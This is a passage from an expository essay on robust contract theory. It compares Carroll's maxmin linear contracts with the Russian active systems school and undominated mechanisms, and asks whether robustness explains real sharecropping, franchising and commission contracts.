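In the running example, this advice supports some protection but not necessarily the maxmin share. The cases in which a quarter share does badly are ordinary, since many workers can get a little done without trying. A half share does better than 40 percent only if the agent can produce more than a third of the normal output without effort. A principal who finds that implausible can offer 40 percent. She should be careful about ruling actions out, however, because she is guarding against ones she does not know about, and her failure to think of an example is weak evidence that none exists.

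Brooks and Du also argue that the worst case is worth studying because the hardest environments tend to produce rules that work elsewhere. They describe how Roger Myerson tried three small examples on a university computer while developing his theory of auctions in the late 1970s. In two of them, the bidders' values were correlated, and private information did not reduce the seller's revenue because the seller could exploit the correlation with side bets. Those bets would fail if the correlation were slightly different. In the third, the values were independent and private information did reduce revenue. Myerson built his theory on that case, and the resulting auctions also perform well in other settings. This single success does not establish a general rule, and Brooks and Du accept that a high guarantee does not by itself make a mechanism good.

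Another complaint is that hardly anyone maximises a worst case. Carroll replies that hardly anyone has a complete prior and maximises expected profit either. He thinks real decisions lie somewhere between these extremes and are hard to model, but that both extremes can be informative. This is a good defence of maxmin models as research tools. It is less helpful to a principal who wants advice, because two equally unrealistic criteria can still lose her different amounts of money.

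### Where the ignorance lies

Carroll's principal knows the exact probability of each outcome under any given action, but has no prior over which actions the agent can take. Carroll acknowledges that the axioms behind the maxmin criterion do not explain why the principal should be ignorant about the available actions in particular. The axioms concern how she treats ambiguity, and she must decide which parts of the problem are ambiguous.

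Her decision can change the contract. In the running example, she should offer a quarter share if she is unsure only of how output varies, and a half share if there may be unknown actions. Suppose instead that the known action yields 200 or nothing, and she has no probabilities for these outcomes either. In the worst case the action yields nothing, so no contract guarantees her a profit.

Researchers in a Russian school called the theory of active systems also used worst cases but reached the opposite conclusion about linear contracts. V. N. Burkov founded the school in 1969 at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Its members study how a governing body should plan and reward its subordinates' work. They have traditionally described unknown parameters by a set of possible values without probabilities and judged a scheme by its worst result over that set.

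According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the active systems school compared three ways to pay an agent. A compensatory scheme reimburses the cost of his action, a step scheme pays a fixed sum once he reaches a target, and a proportional scheme pays a constant rate. In the school's basic models, some compensatory or step scheme was always optimal, and proportional pay never dominated them.

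The reason is easiest to see when the principal observes output directly and the agent's cost of producing output y is proportional to y^β. To get him to produce y, she must set the rate per unit equal to his marginal cost at y. She pays that rate on every unit, so she pays him β times his total cost. In Hurwicz and Shapiro's model, a worker with productivity θ = 100 and a half share receives 25 for an output of 50 that costs him 12.5. The principal could instead pay 12.5 for an output of 50 and nothing for any other output.

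To set the compensatory payment, the principal must know the agent's cost. If θ is really 99, producing 50 costs him 12.6, which is more than the payment, so he refuses and she earns nothing. Under the half share, he produces 49.5 and she keeps 24.75.

The two verdicts are therefore consistent. The Russian models assume that the principal knows the agent's cost function, while Carroll's principal does not know which actions the agent can take. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* adds that the Russian school never used uncertainty about the set of actions to justify linear pay. Since both traditions use worst cases, the maxmin criterion makes linear contracts optimal only when combined with this ignorance of the agent's possible actions.

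### Choosing among contracts with the same guarantee

Several contracts may share the highest guarantee. When the known action yielded 200 or nothing, the half share and the bonus of 100 for an output of 200 both had it, and so does any other contract that pays 100 for an output of 200 and never more than half of output.

The principal's profits under these contracts can differ greatly outside the worst case. If the agent also has a free action that always yields 60, he takes it under the half share, and the principal earns 30. Under the bonus, he sticks with the known action, and she earns 50. If the free action always yields 150, she earns 75 under the half share but still 50 under the bonus.

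*Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) proposes ruling out dominated mechanisms. One mechanism dominates another if it does at least as well in every plausible scenario and better in at least one. For the task worth 1 with a cost between 0 and 1, every payment up to 1 had the same guarantee of zero. A payment of 1 is dominated because it never earns the principal anything, while a payment of 1/2 earns her 1/2 whenever the agent accepts. But no payment below 1 is dominated by another payment, so she still has nearly all her original options.

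A contract can also pass the test without being cautious. In the running example, the quarter share guarantees nothing, yet no other share dominates it. The test is most useful alongside the maxmin criterion, as a check on contracts that tie for the highest guarantee. If only one contract has the highest guarantee, it passes automatically, because any contract that dominated it would have at least as high a guarantee.

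Carroll reports a related objection by Börgers, that a designer can often improve a simple maxmin mechanism outside the worst case by adding features, so the maxmin criterion does not single out the simple version. Carroll accepts the point but thinks theorists can still learn from the simple version.

Taken to an extreme, the objection implies that the principal should ask the agent to describe his entire technology and then use the best contract for it. Carroll considers this unrealistic. Brooks and Du doubt that people could follow such elaborate rules in the way the designer intended. Even if they could, the agent would need a reason to tell the truth, which is why menus did not raise the guarantee in Carroll's model.

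The principal can also ask which guarantee survives a small mistake in what she thinks she knows. If the known action actually yields 199 or nothing, the guarantee of the half share falls from 25 to 24.75. The guarantee of the bonus falls to zero, because the agent never reaches 200 and so gains nothing from the known action. This gives her a reason to prefer the half share. If several contracts pass this test too, she can use a rough prior to choose among them, as the cautious buyer did with the shortlist of procurement menus.

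### When the principal knows something

Few principals know as little as the theory assumes, because they have dealt with other agents and can ask questions. The active systems school asked workers how long they would work at different wages and used the answers to estimate the workers' costs of working. In a survey of 1999–2001, with 406 usable questionnaires from Moscow and the surrounding region, a parabola fitted part of the cost curve well.

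Later surveys, including one with more than 5,500 online responses, showed that an individual's type is hard to predict. Rules based on workers' social and demographic characteristics predicted their responses to wages barely better than a naive guess. An employer could therefore learn the general shape of workers' costs without knowing the costs of a particular applicant. Knowing individual costs would be valuable, since in the school's examples paying everyone the same rate cost 16 to 30 percent more than setting a separate rate for each worker.

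A principal with some confidence in her model can give it a weight. Suppose she believes with probability p that the agent has only the known action, and she plans for the worst case otherwise. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms, she considers every prior that gives the known technology a probability of at least p. If she offers a share of output, her best share in the running example is

α = ½√(1 − p),

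but never less than a quarter. This is 50 percent if p is zero, 40 percent if p is 0.36 and 30 percent if p is 0.64. Once she is 75 percent sure that there are no unknown actions, she should pay no more than the known action requires. The full maxmin share is therefore right only for a principal who gives her own model no weight at all.

The principal may instead believe that her model is only slightly wrong. Sharing a little of her profit can then protect her, as it did when only costs were uncertain. Carroll reports that he and Meng proved a similar result for hidden-action problems, where she loses an amount of order √ε if the model's error is at most ε. No contract can guarantee a smaller order of loss.

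Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another approach, which does not require a sharp boundary between possible and impossible cases. The further an environment is from the decision maker's main model, the larger the loss she accepts in it. Far-fetched cases still affect the contract, but they no longer determine it by themselves.

### Does robustness explain the contracts people use?

Landlords and tenants often split a harvest evenly, franchisees usually pay the franchisor a fixed percentage of sales, and many salespeople earn a commission. Carroll points to studies cited by Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995) and by Chu and Sappington as evidence that such simple contracts are common. But linear contracts could be common for many reasons, so the size of the shares and the use of other contracts are also relevant to explaining them.

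In Carroll's model, an even split is best if the tenant's work costs him a quarter of what it produces. On poorer land, where the same work produces less, he should receive more than half. A custom of splitting output evenly on both good and poor land therefore fits Hurwicz and Shapiro's model better than Carroll's.

Franchising is a harder case. A franchisee who pays 5 percent of sales keeps 95 percent, which is the maxmin share when his costs are about 90 percent of sales. The franchisor's guarantee would then be only 0.25 percent of sales. Franchisees usually also pay an initial fee, and a principal who can collect enough money in advance does best to sell the enterprise outright.

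Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine explain the royalty by the franchisor's own hidden effort. She has to maintain the brand, and she might neglect it if she had no stake in sales. The same reasoning applies to a landlord who helps run the farm. Carroll's model leaves this motive out, because only the agent works.

Bonuses are also common, although they can guarantee much less than the best share. Sales plans whose commission rate rises with sales are easier to explain, because they resemble the contracts that *Robust Contract Designs* recommends for risk-averse agents when the firm is unsure of the output distribution.

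If firms did maximise their guarantees, we might also expect them to draw commission rates at random. This would be hard to detect, because each agent would be offered an ordinary share of output. Firms that pay similar workers different rates would fit the theory, but pay differences have many other possible explanations.

Carroll's own account is looser. Contract writers may use simplified models because they cannot fully describe their problem, and accept any solution that does reasonably well across such models. He compares this to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. This account is more believable than one in which firms calculate worst cases, but it weakens the link to the theorem, because a firm that wants only a decent guarantee could choose a 40 percent share, or even a bonus.

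Simplicity and robustness are separate reasons for choosing a contract. Carroll notes that robust contracts can be very complicated, and that software licences and phone contracts often protect the company by listing one contingency after another. A firm might choose a flat commission because its staff can understand it, whether or not it guarantees the firm the highest payoff.

Linear contracts can also arise when the principal has a prior and output equals effort plus noise that averages zero. Suppose she has chosen a payment for each level of effort, and this schedule curves upwards. She can then offer a menu of straight lines, each touching the schedule at one level of effort. Noise does not change the average payment along a straight line, so each risk-neutral agent picks the line meant for him and works as planned. Laffont and Tirole, and separately McAfee and McMillan, found linear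 menus of this kind. Carroll observes that other menus may do equally well in their models, and that the assumption about noise is quite specific.

Even if robustness explains why real contracts are linear, Carroll's warning applies to models that assume linearity when the technology is known. His examples are Gibbons and Murphy (1992) and Feltham and Xie (1994). In the running example, the optimal contract in such a model would be the quarter share, the only contract in the table with no guarantee.
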